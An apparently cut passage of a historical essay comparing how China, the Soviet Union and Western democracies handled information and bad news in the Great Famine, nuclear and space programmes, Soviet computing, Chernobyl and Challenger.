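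The leadership had a chance to change course when it met at Lushan in July 1959. Peng Dehuai, the defence minister, wrote Mao a letter criticising the Leap and the false reports. Mao took it as an attack on himself, dismissed Peng and began another campaign against "rightists". *The Institutional Causes of China’s Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015) describes Peng as the only top leader known to have raised the possibility of famine, though Fan and colleagues point out that his letter did not mention one. Local officials saw what had happened to him, and that autumn they again reported high yields, although the harvest had fallen by 15 per cent. They also concealed the deaths that followed. The national output figure was 88 per cent too high for 1958 and 59 per cent too high for 1959.

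In Xinyang, a prefecture of Henan, at least a million people died between October 1959 and April 1960 while local leaders stopped refugees from leaving. According to Fan and colleagues, Mao did not hear of it until late October 1960. He then sent other leaders to the provinces and asked his bodyguards to visit their home villages and tell him what they saw. In 1961 the government imported grain, cut procurement and sent workers back to the land. Estimates of the national death toll range from 16.5 million, by the demographer Ansley Coale, to 45 million, by the historian Frank Dikötter.

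### How much did false reports matter?

A poor harvest and heavy procurement alone do not explain the famine. Meng and colleagues calculate that the countryside had enough of the 1959 harvest left after procurement to give each person about 2,300 calories a day, and they put the minimum for survival at about 800. People starved because the food was in the wrong places. Across 19 provinces, death rates during the famine were higher where farms produced more grain per person, a pattern absent in other years. Because the official output figures might be unreliable, the economists estimated harvests from weather, soil, land and population. They found a similar pattern among counties when they measured the famine's severity by the number of survivors born in each year.

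Meng and colleagues attribute this pattern to grain quotas that the government set in advance. Suppose region A normally grows 250 tonnes of grain, region B grows 170 and the city grows none, and in one year out of five both harvests fall by a fifth. Planners who want everyone to eat equally on average will take 106 tonnes from A and 29 from B every year and give the city about 134. A keeps 144 tonnes and B keeps 141 in a normal year, but in a bad year A keeps only 94 and B keeps 107. If each region needs 100 tonnes to survive, people starve in the better farming region even though the country has enough food. Meng and colleagues estimate that this mechanism accounts for 32 to 43 per cent of famine deaths.

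This can happen even if nobody lies. In fact, a quota that ignores local reports gives officials less reason to falsify them.

In a preliminary draft, Fan and colleagues dispute that the system was inherently rigid. Their test relies on different levels of government having controlled different flows of grain. Beijing decided how much each province had to send out. From 1958, provincial officials decided how much of the remaining procured grain to sell back to villages, and they could do so without telling Beijing. If both levels knew about a shortage, both should have responded. The table shows the draft's estimates of what happened, on average, for every 100 tonnes by which a province's harvest fell below its 1955–57 level.

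| Year | Reduction in grain sent out of the province (tonnes) | Extra grain sold back to villages (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 1954 | 28 | 22 |
| 1956 | 29 | 26 |
| 1958 | 3 | 13 |
| 1959 | −4 | 15 |
| 1960 | 4 | 11 |
| 1961 | 12 | 5 |

The figures in the first column for 1958, 1959 and 1960 are statistically indistinguishable from zero. Beijing helped provinces with poor harvests in 1954, 1956 and 1961, but not in the two worst years of the famine. Provincial officials were sending extra grain to hungry villages in those two years. Fan and colleagues conclude that provincial officials knew about the famine and Beijing largely did not.

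Meng and colleagues interpret the 1950s differently. They cite evidence that relief in 1954 was out of proportion to the losses, and say Beijing did not respond systematically to the famine until the summer of 1960. They accept that exaggeration would have made over-procurement worse, but argue that it could not have produced the regional pattern if the government had adjusted its quotas after the harvest. The two explanations complement each other, because an inflated forecast does the most damage when nobody revises the quota based on it.

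Some officials took more grain than others, and Kung and Chen (2011), in *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura*, thought the reason was ambition. They compared provinces run by full members of the party's Central Committee with provinces run by alternate members, who ranked just below them and had more to gain from promotion. The rate of excess procurement was about 3 per cent higher under alternate members, and political rank seemed to explain nearly 17 per cent of the excess death rate.

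We shouldn't rely on these numbers. The American Political Science Review's editors warned in an *Expression of Concern* (2023) that the article may contain errors that make its core findings unreliable, and that the original data are unavailable. *The Emperor Strikes Back* (Kung 2014) revisited the question by comparing leaders ranked just above and just below the line between the two grades, assuming they were otherwise similar. The procurement gap between these two groups was three times the average gap. This gives the ambition theory some support, but China had only about two dozen provinces, so the comparison depends on very few people.

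Evidence from about 1,400 counties also points to the role of fear. Researchers He and Wu collected the number of people purged in each county in 1957 and 1958. A county with 226 victims was 11 percentage points more likely than one with 55 to lose so much grain that its people were left with less than a subsistence ration. Its predicted death rate in a famine year was 28 per thousand, compared with 26 in the county with fewer victims. Officials in heavily purged counties also exaggerated their harvests more. The effect on deaths is small relative to the famine's overall death toll, although He and Wu think that gaps in the county records may have led them to underestimate it.

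It is harder to settle whether Mao lacked information. Fan and colleagues infer ignorance from inaction, which assumes that he would have sent help if he had known. But in April 1959 he circulated a report that 25 million people in 15 provinces were short of food. Beijing told the provinces that reported shortages to find their own solutions, and some months later they falsely replied that the problem was under control. Zhou's *Re-examining the History of the Great Famine in China through Documentary Evidence* (2016) draws on state archives to argue that the Leap's failure was quickly evident and deliberately neglected. Mao probably did not know the scale of the famine until late 1960, but by punishing Peng he had made it much less likely that anyone would tell him.

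### The bomb

Mao and other leaders decided to develop nuclear weapons on 15 January 1955, at a meeting where scientists showed them a piece of uranium ore and a Geiger counter. The Soviet Union supplied a research reactor, trained Chinese physicists, and provided equipment for a uranium enrichment plant at Lanzhou. In October 1957 it also promised a sample bomb. But the alliance broke down. In June 1959 Moscow wrote that it would not send the bomb, and in the summer of 1960 it recalled all its specialists. The Chinese code-named their own device 596, after the year and month of the Soviet letter.

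With the country starving, some leaders wanted to suspend the programme. Nie Rongzhen, the marshal in charge of defence science, argued for continuing it and won in the summer of 1961. He had persuaded the army and navy to send fish, meat and soya beans to the research institutes, where hunger was making people ill. His 14-point policy for the institutes reserved five-sixths of the working week for research, which limited the time available for political meetings. From late 1962 a commission under Zhou Enlai could order ministries to supply what the project needed. *You Can’t Always Get What You Want* (Hibbs, 2013), a review of Jacques Hymans's book on how states manage nuclear programmes, describes Nie as an organisational "genius" whom Mao left free to manage the scientists.

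The Lanzhou plant produced weapons-grade uranium in January 1964. On 16 October China exploded a 22-kiloton bomb at Lop Nur, in the western desert.

Hibbs puts the time to China's first nuclear test at about half a decade, which is right counting from the loss of Soviet help. Counting from the decision of January 1955, it took nine years and nine months. France, a democracy, began secret preparatory work in December 1954 and tested its bomb in February 1960, just over five years later. The comparison is not fair, because France was much richer than China and had more physicists, but China's first bomb is still not good evidence that dictatorships are faster.

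The hydrogen bomb is better evidence for the speed claim. China tested one on 17 June 1967, 32 months after its first atomic bomb. The same step took the United States 88 months, the Soviet Union 75, Britain 61 and France 102. Britain and France also knew that such a weapon was possible, so that knowledge doesn't explain why China was faster than they were. China was faster partly because it started early. A small theory group had begun work on the hydrogen bomb by early 1961, while the main weapons team was still designing the atomic bomb, and the two groups joined forces in 1965.

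Much of the evidence about how the project ran comes from its own veterans. According to the Arms Control Association's *September 2026 Books of Note* (2026), former employees began publishing their recollections in the 1990s, and Hui Zhang's recent history of the Chinese bomb draws on them. People who worked on a national triumph may remember its managers as wiser than they were. The test dates are not in doubt, but we should treat stories about Nie's care for his scientists with a little caution.

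### What the Cultural Revolution did

In 1966 Mao launched the Cultural Revolution, a campaign against supposed enemies within the party and among the educated. It closed universities and set rival factions fighting in workplaces across the country. *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3* (McAllister, Chase and colleagues, 2013), which also discusses Hymans's book, observes that Chinese leaders respected the nuclear scientists up to the 1964 test, and that the programme later came close to failure.

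Zhou and Nie tried to keep the factions out of the most important weapons sites, but could not protect everyone. In June 1968 a mob beat to death Yao Tongbin, a leading specialist in missile materials. Zhou then ordered protection for a list of key scientists. That October Zhao Jiuzhang, the physicist who had led the early work on a satellite, killed himself. Investigators who arrived at the nuclear weapons plant in Qinghai in 1969 accused much of the staff of spying, and several people died.

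The satellite project survived these losses. On 24 April 1970 China put Dongfanghong 1 into orbit, where it broadcast the song "The East Is Red". The rocket was adapted from a military missile, so the satellite benefited from the priority given to missiles.

The submarine-launched missile suffered more. Engineers had to develop a large solid-fuel motor while others built a nuclear submarine to carry the weapon. China first launched one successfully from underwater in 1982, about 15 years after the project began. Gaurav Kampani, a reviewer in McAllister and colleagues, accepts that the project was fully exposed to Mao's politics. But he finds it odd that work remained slow after Mao's death, when institutions were stronger and foreign technology was easier to obtain. Technical difficulty must therefore explain part of the delay.

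### Why the results differed

A harvest can be checked, as a bomb test can, because anyone can weigh grain. But local officials did the weighing and ran the granaries, and the state had closed the private markets where rising prices would have revealed a shortage. Backyard steel had a more independent check, because industrial users could see that the metal was bad, and the government wrote it off within a year.

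Scientists also made absurd promises in 1958, when the Academy of Sciences planned to launch a satellite within about two years. Zhao Jiuzhang led a delegation to the Soviet Union and came back convinced that China was not ready, and the leadership shelved the plan in early 1959. A commune could invent a record wheat yield, but other countries would have known if China had failed to put a satellite in orbit. Conclusive tests therefore explain much of the difference between farming and strategic technology, but they do not explain the damage after 1966, when weapons tests were still conclusive.

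The number of reporting levels explains less than one might expect. News about grain had to pass from the production team through the brigade, commune, county, prefecture and province to Beijing, while Nie could speak to Zhou or Mao directly. But the evidence from Fan and colleagues suggests that provincial officials already knew about the shortages in 1959. The news did not get from the provinces to Mao, so removing the lower levels would not have helped much.

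Protection mattered more, but it depended on what the bad news implied. Peng and Nie were both marshals with access to Mao. Peng's letter meant that Mao's own policy was failing. Nie's reports that the Soviets had left or that a plant was late described obstacles to something Mao wanted, so Mao had no reason to feel accused. Soviet physicists had a similar advantage after Hiroshima, when they could report delays without casting doubt on the whole project. Still, treating scientists well was not enough by itself. Kampani argues that Mao's government interfered in its bomb project more than Saddam Hussein's did in Iraq's, and that China succeeded because its scientists were more professional.

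The bomb project was also small enough to protect. In 1961 the state could find extra food for its weapons scientists, and Zhou could choose their managers himself. Neither was possible for more than 500 million peasants. But size cannot be the main reason for the famine, because India was also poor, rural and enormous, and it has had no famine close to this scale since independence. The economist Amartya Sen attributes this to elections and a free press, which make it hard for a government to ignore hunger.

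Mao's power was at its height when the famine began, but the famine had weakened him by the time the atomic bomb was nearing completion. Fan and colleagues describe how Liu Shaoqi, the second-ranking leader, largely sidelined him after a party conference in 1962. The Cultural Revolution removed Liu and restored Mao's dominance, and the weapons programme then suffered. This suggests that one-man rule did more harm than one-party rule, although a single country's history can't prove it. The hydrogen bomb fits this pattern less well, since China tested it a year into the Cultural Revolution, but its designers had worked out the main principle by the end of 1965.

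## 1957 to 1992: Soviet rockets, computers and reactors

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, and its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, soon cited it as proof that the Soviet system was overtaking the West. Many foreigners agreed. Mao told Chinese students in Moscow that November that the east wind would prevail over the west wind. When the United States tried to launch a satellite in December, the rocket rose a few feet and collapsed in flames, and Soviet diplomats at the United Nations offered the Americans development aid. In every European country, people who thought the Soviet Union was the stronger power came to outnumber those who thought the United States was, according to Erickson's *Revisiting the U.S.-Soviet space race* (2018). On 12 April 1961 Yuri Gagarin became the first person in orbit, which made the claim that the Soviet Union developed technology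 faster look even stronger.

### Why the Soviet Union was first

Sputnik and Gagarin both went up on versions of the R-7, a long-range missile that Sergei Korolev's design bureau had built to carry a hydrogen bomb. Soviet bombs were heavier than American ones, so the missile had to lift more than five tonnes. This meant Soviet engineers could put ordinary, bulky equipment into orbit, while the Americans, with smaller rockets, had to learn to make their equipment lighter.

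The R-7 rocket was a true priority programme. According to *Challenge to Apollo* (2000), Asif Siddiqi's history for NASA, the government declared it a project of "state importance" in July 1954 and assigned about 200 institutes and design bureaus to work on it. Before approving the design, ministers had a commission of independent scientists and engineers review 15 volumes of plans.

Even so, officials sometimes withheld awkward news. Another commission chose a launch site in the Kazakh desert because the missile's guidance system needed radio stations on both sides of its flight path. Two designers then removed that requirement, but the commission's members were apparently too afraid of Marshal Georgy Zhukov, the defence minister, to tell him that the reason for their choice no longer applied. Their silence did no harm because the site had other advantages.

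Khrushchev's son Sergei, a missile engineer, later explained the Soviet lead in space by saying "we were in a great hurry, while they were not." Korolev had planned to launch a large scientific satellite first. When it ran late, he substituted Sputnik, an 84-kilogram metal ball with little inside except batteries and a radio transmitter. Engineers then put Sputnik 2 together in a few weeks to fly in time for the fortieth anniversary of the revolution. Its passenger, the dog Laika, died of overheating within hours, which Soviet officials concealed for decades.

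The United States could have tried to launch a satellite sooner. In September 1956, an Army team under Wernher von Braun flew a rocket that could probably have put a small satellite into orbit, but the Eisenhower administration had given that job to another project. After von Braun's team got permission in November 1957, it put a satellite into orbit in 84 days.

These firsts were also a poor guide to military strength. Crews needed up to 20 hours to prepare an R-7 for launch, and the Soviet Union deployed only a handful. According to the Soviet physicist Roald Sagdeev, whom Erickson quotes, the United States had 17 times as many long-range nuclear warheads as the Soviet Union during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

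### Two decisions to go to the Moon

The Soviet Union decided to attempt a Moon landing three years later than the United States, although quick decisions are supposed to be a dictatorship's clearest advantage. On 25 May 1961 President Kennedy asked Congress to commit the country to landing a man on the Moon before the end of the decade. Soviet leaders hardly noticed because they thought they were comfortably ahead, and they began to worry that NASA was serious only in 1963. On 3 August 1964 they issued a secret decree that called for a landing in 1967 or 1968. Siddiqi (2004), in *A secret uncovered*, published its details from a draft he had found in a Moscow archive.

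The late start only partly explains why the Soviet Union lost the race to the Moon. Apollo 11 landed on 20 July 1969, a little over eight years after Kennedy's speech. The Soviet Moon rocket, the N1, failed for the fourth time in four launches in November 1972, also a little over eight years after the Soviet decree. Korolev's bureau had been working on the rocket since 1960.

The decree also split the work, giving the landing to Korolev and a simpler flight around the Moon to his rival Vladimir Chelomei, each with his own rocket and spacecraft. Chelomei, who employed Khrushchev's son Sergei, lost his protection when Khrushchev fell from power that October. A year later the government gave the spacecraft for the flight around the Moon to Korolev, who had asked for a single combined programme. But it kept Chelomei's rocket for that flight, so the two programmes continued side by side. It kept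 the rocket partly because it wanted the flight by November 1967, the revolution's fiftieth anniversary, and the N1 could not be ready by then.

The rivalry behind this was normal. Siddiqi's *Fighting Each Other* (2014) describes a kind of market in which Soviet chief designers competed for state contracts, exaggerated what their machines could do and promised impossible dates. The Military-Industrial Commission officials who had to choose among their proposals understood missiles but had little idea how to judge a spacecraft. They also feared offending a designer's patrons, so they often approved several proposals for the same job. Leonid Brezhnev, Khrushchev's successor, later settled a similar dispute by paying for two almost identical missiles, which wasted billions of rubles.

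### The propellant quarrel

Korolev wanted the N1 to burn kerosene with liquid oxygen, which gives more push per kilogram than the alternatives then available for a first stage. Oxygen stays liquid only below about −183 °C, so crews cannot leave it in a rocket for long. Valentin Glushko, the country's leading designer of rocket engines, preferred nitrogen tetroxide and a hydrazine fuel. Both are poisonous, and together they give less push, but they can be stored at ordinary temperatures and ignite on contact. The armed forces wanted them for missiles that had to stand ready to fire. Glushko also had a good engineering reason to avoid oxygen, because his last attempt at a large single-chamber oxygen engine had ended with model after model exploding on the test stand.

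In July 1962 the mathematician Mstislav Keldysh led a commission that spent two weeks on the N1 and voted unanimously for the propellants Korolev wanted. Glushko then refused to build the engines, which a designer could hardly have done under Stalin. Khrushchev invited the two men and their wives to his country house but could not reconcile them. Korolev turned to Nikolai Kuznetsov, who designed aircraft engines and had never flown a rocket engine.

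Glushko kept attacking the project for years, and once told the government that Kuznetsov's engine was "not fit for work". A rival team can be a useful check, as Tamm's group was when it found the error in the first Soviet hydrogen bomb design, but somebody competent and neutral has to judge between the rivals. The officials couldn't do that here, since both sides had cited American practice in their own favour and the officials could not tell what the Americans were really doing. In November 1967 the government paid Chelomei and Glushko to start designing a competing Moon rocket, although more than 500 organisations were already working on the N1. It dropped the rival design the next year.

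The landing was never the top priority for resources either. The armed forces held much of the money and did not want to spend it on Moon flights. Marshal Rodion Malinovsky, the defence minister, told air force officials in January 1965 that the country could not afford them. His successor, Andrei Grechko, answered a request for help with "I won't give you personnel. I won't give you money."

### Thirty engines

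The shortage of money damaged testing most. The N1's first stage had 30 engines. If each engine has a 1 per cent chance of failing, the chance that all 30 work is 74 per cent. The designers allowed for this with a control system that would switch off a faulty engine and the one opposite it to keep the rocket balanced. But they could only find out whether the engines, pipework and control system worked together by firing the whole stage.

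In 1963 the programme's managers decided that they had neither the time nor the money for a test stand that big. Engineers could not test every engine separately either, because some of the valves worked only once. They test-fired two engines from each batch of six and installed the other four.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Yes, There Was a Moon Race* (1990) gives an early account of the four flights. In February 1969, about a minute into the first flight, a fire broke out in the rocket's tail and the control system shut down every engine. The second rocket exploded on 3 July 1969 and destroyed its launch pad, 13 days before Apollo 11 took off. The third, in June 1971, began to spin, and its steering engines could not stop it. The fourth, in November 1972, flew for 107 seconds before another fire ended the flight, when the first stage had almost finished its burn. Firing the full stage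 on the ground would probably have exposed some of these faults, but not the spin, which was caused by gas flow around the rising rocket.

Kuznetsov's engines eventually became reliable. By early 1977 he had run 40 improved engines for an average of at least 7,000 seconds each, when they needed only 600 to qualify. But Glushko, who took over Korolev's old bureau in 1974, had already stopped the N1 and ordered the remaining rockets destroyed. Glushko then chose kerosene and liquid oxygen for his own next giant rocket. Kuznetsov hid dozens of his engines in a storehouse. American companies bought some of them in the 1990s and flew them from 2013, though one failed in 2014 and destroyed its rocket. The 1962 commission's choice was therefore defensible, but the state had not paid for the testing it required.

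### How NASA coordinated Apollo

NASA also had rival contractors and quarrelling engineers, but it had the authority to settle their disputes. Erickson attributes its success to systems management, a set of methods for running large technical projects, which American firms and the armed forces had developed for missiles in the 1950s. In September 1961, NASA adopted a scheduling method from the Navy. Planners listed 90,000 key events for 800 organisations, how long each event would take and which events had to come before it. The longest chain of dependent events set the earliest possible landing date. A two-week delay in that chain would postpone the landing by two weeks, but a delay elsewhere might not postpone it, so managers knew where to send help.

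NASA also controlled changes to the design. An engineer who wanted to make the lunar lander ten kilograms heavier had to submit the change for approval. Others worked out how it would affect the rocket, the budget and the schedule, and then a board decided. Soviet managers, by contrast, had no central plan for holding dozens of subcontractors to their deadlines, and some factories did not know they were supposed to deliver parts.

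NASA also kept a representative at each contractor's plant, with access to everyone there. During ten years of testing the lander, technicians recorded 14,247 failures or anomalies. They could not explain 22 of them, but replaced the parts involved anyway. The high total suggests that technicians did not expect to be punished for reporting faults.

The democracy had the more centralised project in this race. Congress funded the American programme and one agency ran it, whereas only the top Soviet leadership could give orders to all the design bureaus. One-party rule did not make this divided authority inevitable. The Soviet atomic bomb project had a single directorate, and in 1958 Korolev and Keldysh asked the government to create central civilian institutions for space, but it refused.

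Erickson goes further and argues that systems management depends on open negotiation and trust, which a closed dictatorship cannot easily provide. This is plausible, but one of his main sources is Joseph Gavin, who directed the lunar lander programme at Grumman, which built it. Having been on the winning side of the race to the Moon, Gavin may credit management methods for success that was partly due to the budget.

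Two fatal accidents in 1967 support the argument about openness better. On 27 January a fire killed three astronauts in an Apollo capsule during a ground test. About 1,500 technicians spent ten weeks on a 3,300-page report, and the manufacturer, North American Aviation, reorganised its top management. But NASA had not told Congress about a scathing review of the company's work that one of NASA's generals had sent the company in December 1965. Congress learned of it only when Senator Walter Mondale raised it after the fire.

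On 24 April 1967 Vladimir Komarov died when the parachute of Soyuz 1 failed. His superiors had sent him up after three unsuccessful uncrewed missions. Factory workers knew that someone had violated the parachute testing procedure but said nothing to avoid incriminating themselves. Even the secret internal report omitted the real cause, and investigators blamed a parachute designer who had done nothing wrong. A second spacecraft that was due to meet Komarov's in orbit probably had the same defect.

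### What the Moon programmes cost

Historians' estimates of what the Soviet Moon landing program cost differ by a factor of about four, partly because they count different things. The 1964 decree set aside 700 million rubles for the landing in 1965–70. Siddiqi estimates that the project used about 1.58 billion between 1966 and 1970, which suggests the budget was unrealistic. His NASA history gives 3.6 billion rubles by the start of 1973, including 2.4 billion for the rocket, and perhaps 4 to 4.5 billion in the end. Counting only the rocket, or stopping in 1970, therefore gives about half the full cost or less.

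Converting rubles into dollars causes more trouble. The official rate was roughly one dollar to the ruble, but the Soviet state set both the rate and most prices. Siddiqi uses three dollars to the ruble, a rough guess at what the same industrial work would have cost in the United States. This gives $12–13.5 billion, about half the cost of Apollo. Charles Sheldon, an analyst at the Library of Congress, worked from the size of the Soviet economy instead and got the equivalent of $49 billion, compared with $20 billion for Apollo. His figure is a better measure of the burden on a poorer country than of the hardware it bought. Soviet officials may not have known the cost themselves. In 1975 a journalist asked one what his country was spending on a joint flight with the Americans, and after half an hour of talk the official admitted he had no idea.

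The Soviet Union also got a weaker system for its money. Even after an upgrade, the N1 was meant to lift 95 tonnes into low orbit, compared with about 130 for the American Saturn V. Soviet electronics were bulky, and industry could not supply the liquid hydrogen that made the Saturn V's upper stages efficient. The planned Soviet lander weighed 5.5 tonnes and would have carried one man, while the American lander weighed 15 tonnes and carried two. The Soviet pilot would have had 25 seconds to choose a landing place.

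Soviet censors kept the moon project out of the press until August 1989. In 1974, the American newscaster Walter Cronkite had told viewers that the Russians had never been in the race. Secrecy spared the leadership embarrassment, but it also meant that, before the government began its next big project, nobody outside the industry could ask why the N1 had failed.

### Copying a shuttle and a computer

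In February 1976 Soviet leaders ordered their own version of the American space shuttle, against the advice of most senior designers. Keldysh's institute had correctly worked out that the American shuttle could never be as cheap to fly as NASA promised. Its scientists then concluded that the shuttle must have a hidden military purpose, perhaps a surprise attack on Moscow. One of them, Efraim Akim, later said they decided to copy it "without a full understanding of its mission". The Soviet shuttle, Buran, flew once, without a crew, in November 1988. With its launcher it cost 14 billion rubles, more than three times as much as the Moon landing project.

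The Soviet Union had better reasons for copying American computers. Soviet engineers had built some good machines by the mid-1960s, but different ministries ordered different models, which could not run each other's programs, and there was little software for any of them. In the late 1960s the government decided to standardise on a copy of the IBM System/360, a family of compatible computers that IBM had announced in 1964. Copying it gave Soviet users a large stock of tested programs. Sergei Lebedev, the leading Soviet computer designer, opposed the decision because he feared it would keep Soviet computing permanently behind.

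The first Soviet copies of IBM's 1964 computers appeared in the early 1970s, when IBM was already selling the next generation. Copying had worked better for the bomb, because a copy of the 1945 plutonium bomb was still a formidable weapon in 1949. The Soviet Union also had few private customers who could complain about a bad computer or buy a different one, so there was less pressure to improve the chips. Bulky electronics were one reason the N1 rocket could carry so little to the Moon.

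A plan for a national computer network failed because of the ministries, despite the backing of able scientists. In the early 1960s Viktor Glushkov, a mathematician in Kyiv, began to promote what became OGAS, a network that would connect factories with some 200 regional centres and a main centre in Moscow, so that planners could see stocks and output across the country in near real time. Glushkov estimated the cost at 20 billion rubles over 15 years and warned that the work would be harder than the space and nuclear programmes combined.

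Benjamin Peters tells the story in *How Not to Network a Nation* (2016). The Central Statistical Administration and the finance ministry each feared that the network would give the other more power. At a Politburo meeting on 1 October 1970, the finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov, argued for a more modest plan and praised a poultry farm where a computer controlled the lights and music to make hens lay more eggs. Brezhnev and the prime minister were away. The meeting approved separate computer systems for ministries and factories but left out the network that would have joined them. Many factory managers were relieved, because they had always understated what they could produce to get easy targets.

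In the United States, the Defense Department's research agency paid universities and a private contractor to build ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet, which linked its first four sites in late 1969. The agency did not need the consent of rival departments. Peters observes that the capitalists cooperated with the help of state money, while the socialists competed with one another. The comparison is a little unfair to Glushkov, because ARPANET only had to link some research computers and OGAS was supposed to help manage an entire economy, although the Politburo could also have started with four sites.

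### Chernobyl

The RBMK, the type of reactor at Chernobyl in Ukraine, contains a large stack of graphite with over 1,600 vertical tubes through it. The tubes hold uranium fuel, and water flows past the fuel to cool it. The graphite keeps the reaction going by slowing the neutrons that split uranium. The water absorbs some neutrons, which limits the reaction. If the water turns to steam, it absorbs fewer neutrons, so the reaction speeds up and the extra heat makes more steam. At low power this feedback could get out of control.

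Operators slowed or stopped the reaction by lowering rods of boron, which absorbs neutrons strongly. In most of these rods, a length of graphite hung beneath the boron to keep water out of the channel when the rod was up. The graphite was shorter than the core, so more than a metre of water remained below it. When a fully raised rod began to descend, the graphite pushed this water out before the boron reached the lower part of the core. For a few seconds, the rod replaced water, which absorbs neutrons, with graphite, which absorbs far fewer. If many rods started from the top together, the emergency shutdown could increase the reactor's power.

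On 26 April 1986 the staff were carrying out a delayed electrical test and had raised nearly all the rods to keep the reactor running at low power. At 1.23 a.m. they pressed the shutdown button. Power surged, the water flashed to steam, and explosions destroyed the reactor within seconds. About 30 people died in the next few months. A United Nations-backed group estimated in 2005 that cancers might eventually kill up to 4,000 of the people exposed to the most radiation.

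The designers had already had two warnings. In November 1975 part of an RBMK near Leningrad overheated after a local power surge, and a fuel channel broke. The investigators learned much about how unstable the reactor could be, but the ministry that ran the plant kept the details secret. Chernobyl belonged to a different ministry, and its operators did not get a proper account. In 1983 physicists starting up a new RBMK at Ignalina, in Lithuania, saw the power rise as the control rods went in. The chief designer's institute wrote to the other plants that it planned to limit how far operators could raise the rods. It never imposed the limit, and the operating instructions did not explain the danger. The experts apparently believed the conditions for it would never occur.

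This case meets the test for the claim about bad information unusually well. People lower down knew about the fault, and there is no sign that the country's leaders did. Had they known, they would probably have ordered a limit on the rods, because it would have been cheap. Fear seems to have mattered less than the lack of an independent check. The institutes that had designed the reactor also judged its safety, and Anatoly Aleksandrov, who had led the scientific work on it, was president of the Academy of Sciences.

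The Soviet government announced the Chernobyl accident on the evening of 28 April 1986, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. By early July the Politburo had heard in secret that the reactor's design was partly to blame. In public the government blamed the operators, and Soviet scientists gave much the same account to foreign experts in Vienna that August. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advises the UN's atomic agency, largely accepted this account in its first report on the accident. In 1987 a Soviet court sentenced six of the plant's staff to prison or labour camp.

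After more information came out of the Soviet Union, the group published a revised report, INSAG-7, in November 1992. It shifted most of the emphasis to the reactor's design, especially the control rods, and to a country-wide failure to put safety first. It found that some of the operators' supposed violations were not against any rule in force at the time. It still criticised them for running the reactor in a state they did not understand, though they could hardly have understood it with the information they had.

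### Challenger

Three months before Chernobyl, on 28 January 1986, the American space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch and its crew of seven died. The shuttle's solid-fuel boosters were built in sections, and rubber O-rings sealed the joints between them against hot gas. Engineers at the manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, had been finding damaged rings after flights since 1981. The worst leak followed a cold launch in January 1985. That July one of the engineers, Roger Boisjoly, warned his managers in writing of "a catastrophe of the highest order".

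The evening before the launch, with a freezing night forecast, Thiokol's engineers advised NASA by telephone not to launch below 53 °F (12 °C). A NASA manager asked whether they wanted him to wait until April. During a private discussion among Thiokol's managers, one told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The company then recommended the launch. NASA's top launch officials never heard that the engineers had objected.

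Richard Feynman, a physicist on the presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident, asked how likely a shuttle was to be lost on any one flight. Some working engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. Challenger was lost on the 25th shuttle flight. The chance of at least one loss in 25 flights is 22 per cent using the engineers' figure and 0.025 per cent using the managers'. By the time the shuttles retired in 2011, NASA had lost two in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

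The managers' estimate of the risk was a thousand times lower than the engineers', even though they did not answer to a dictator. The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that managers did not knowingly gamble with the crew's lives. Each time a shuttle came back safely with damaged rings, both engineers and managers became more willing to accept the damage. The experts who thought that an RBMK would never get into a dangerous state had made a similar mistake.

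The two governments behaved very differently after the accidents.

| Time after the accident | Chernobyl | Challenger |
|---|---|---|
| Government acknowledges it | 2 days | Same day |
| Official public report puts the main emphasis on design and organisation | More than 6 years (INSAG-7) | 4 months |
| First technical corrections in use | Within months | 32 months, when flights resumed |

The Soviet Union was quick to make the reactors safer. Within months, engineers restricted the movement of the control rods, and they later replaced the rods and made them insert faster. Moscow needed the electricity, so it could not shut down every RBMK for two years the way NASA grounded its shuttles. But the Soviet Union was slow to tell the truth about the cause, and its courts punished operators whom it had not told about the fault.

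In the United States, the commission questioned managers and engineers in front of television cameras. Thiokol moved Boisjoly and his colleague Allan McDonald to lesser duties after they testified. When members of Congress protested, the company put McDonald in charge of redesigning the joint. Engineers who spoke up could still be punished, but outsiders could make the company reverse the punishment. Challenger had exploded on live television, so no one could have hidden the accident.

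### When democracies hid bad news

An American warning much like the one from Leningrad had also failed to reach reactor operators. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had built the reactor, urged the company to alert its other customers. It had not done so by March 1979, when operators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania made the same mistake and about half the core melted. A presidential commission described the missed warning in a public report seven months later. As with Challenger, the Americans' advantage was mainly that outsiders found out sooner.

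Democracies were much less open about military reactors. In September 1957 a waste tank exploded at the Soviet plutonium complex in the Urals. The authorities emptied nearby villages without telling people why, and did not admit to the explosion until 1989. Eleven days after the explosion, a fire broke out in a British reactor at Windscale that made plutonium for bombs. The British government banned the sale of local milk within days and published a short account. But the prime minister, Harold Macmillan, held back the full report because he feared it would discourage the United States from sharing nuclear secrets, and the public did not see it until 1988.

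The British warned the people who might drink the milk, but the US government gave no warning in December 1949, when the plutonium plant at Hanford, in Washington state, deliberately released radioactive iodine to help the armed forces learn how to detect Soviet plants. People living downwind found out in 1986, after local campaigners and journalists had pressed for the records.

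## 1970 to 2003: why later nuclear programmes were slower

Nuclear weapons programmes begun from 1970 onward took longer and failed more often than earlier ones, as Hymans pointed out in *Botching the Bomb* (2012). Building a bomb should have become easier, because much of the physics was public by 1970 and machine tools and computers kept improving. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, China, Israel and India all began dedicated weapons projects before 1970. All seven succeeded, in about seven years on average. Ten more countries had begun one by the time Hymans wrote. South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea succeeded, in about 17 years on average, and only South Africa was quick. Libya, South Korea, Yugoslavia, Brazil, Iraq and Syria failed, and Iran's effort was unfinished.

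Luck is an unlikely explanation. Ten of the 16 projects other than Iran's succeeded, including all seven early ones. If the ten successes had been spread at random among the 16, the chance of all seven early projects succeeding would have been about 1 per cent.

### Hymans's explanation

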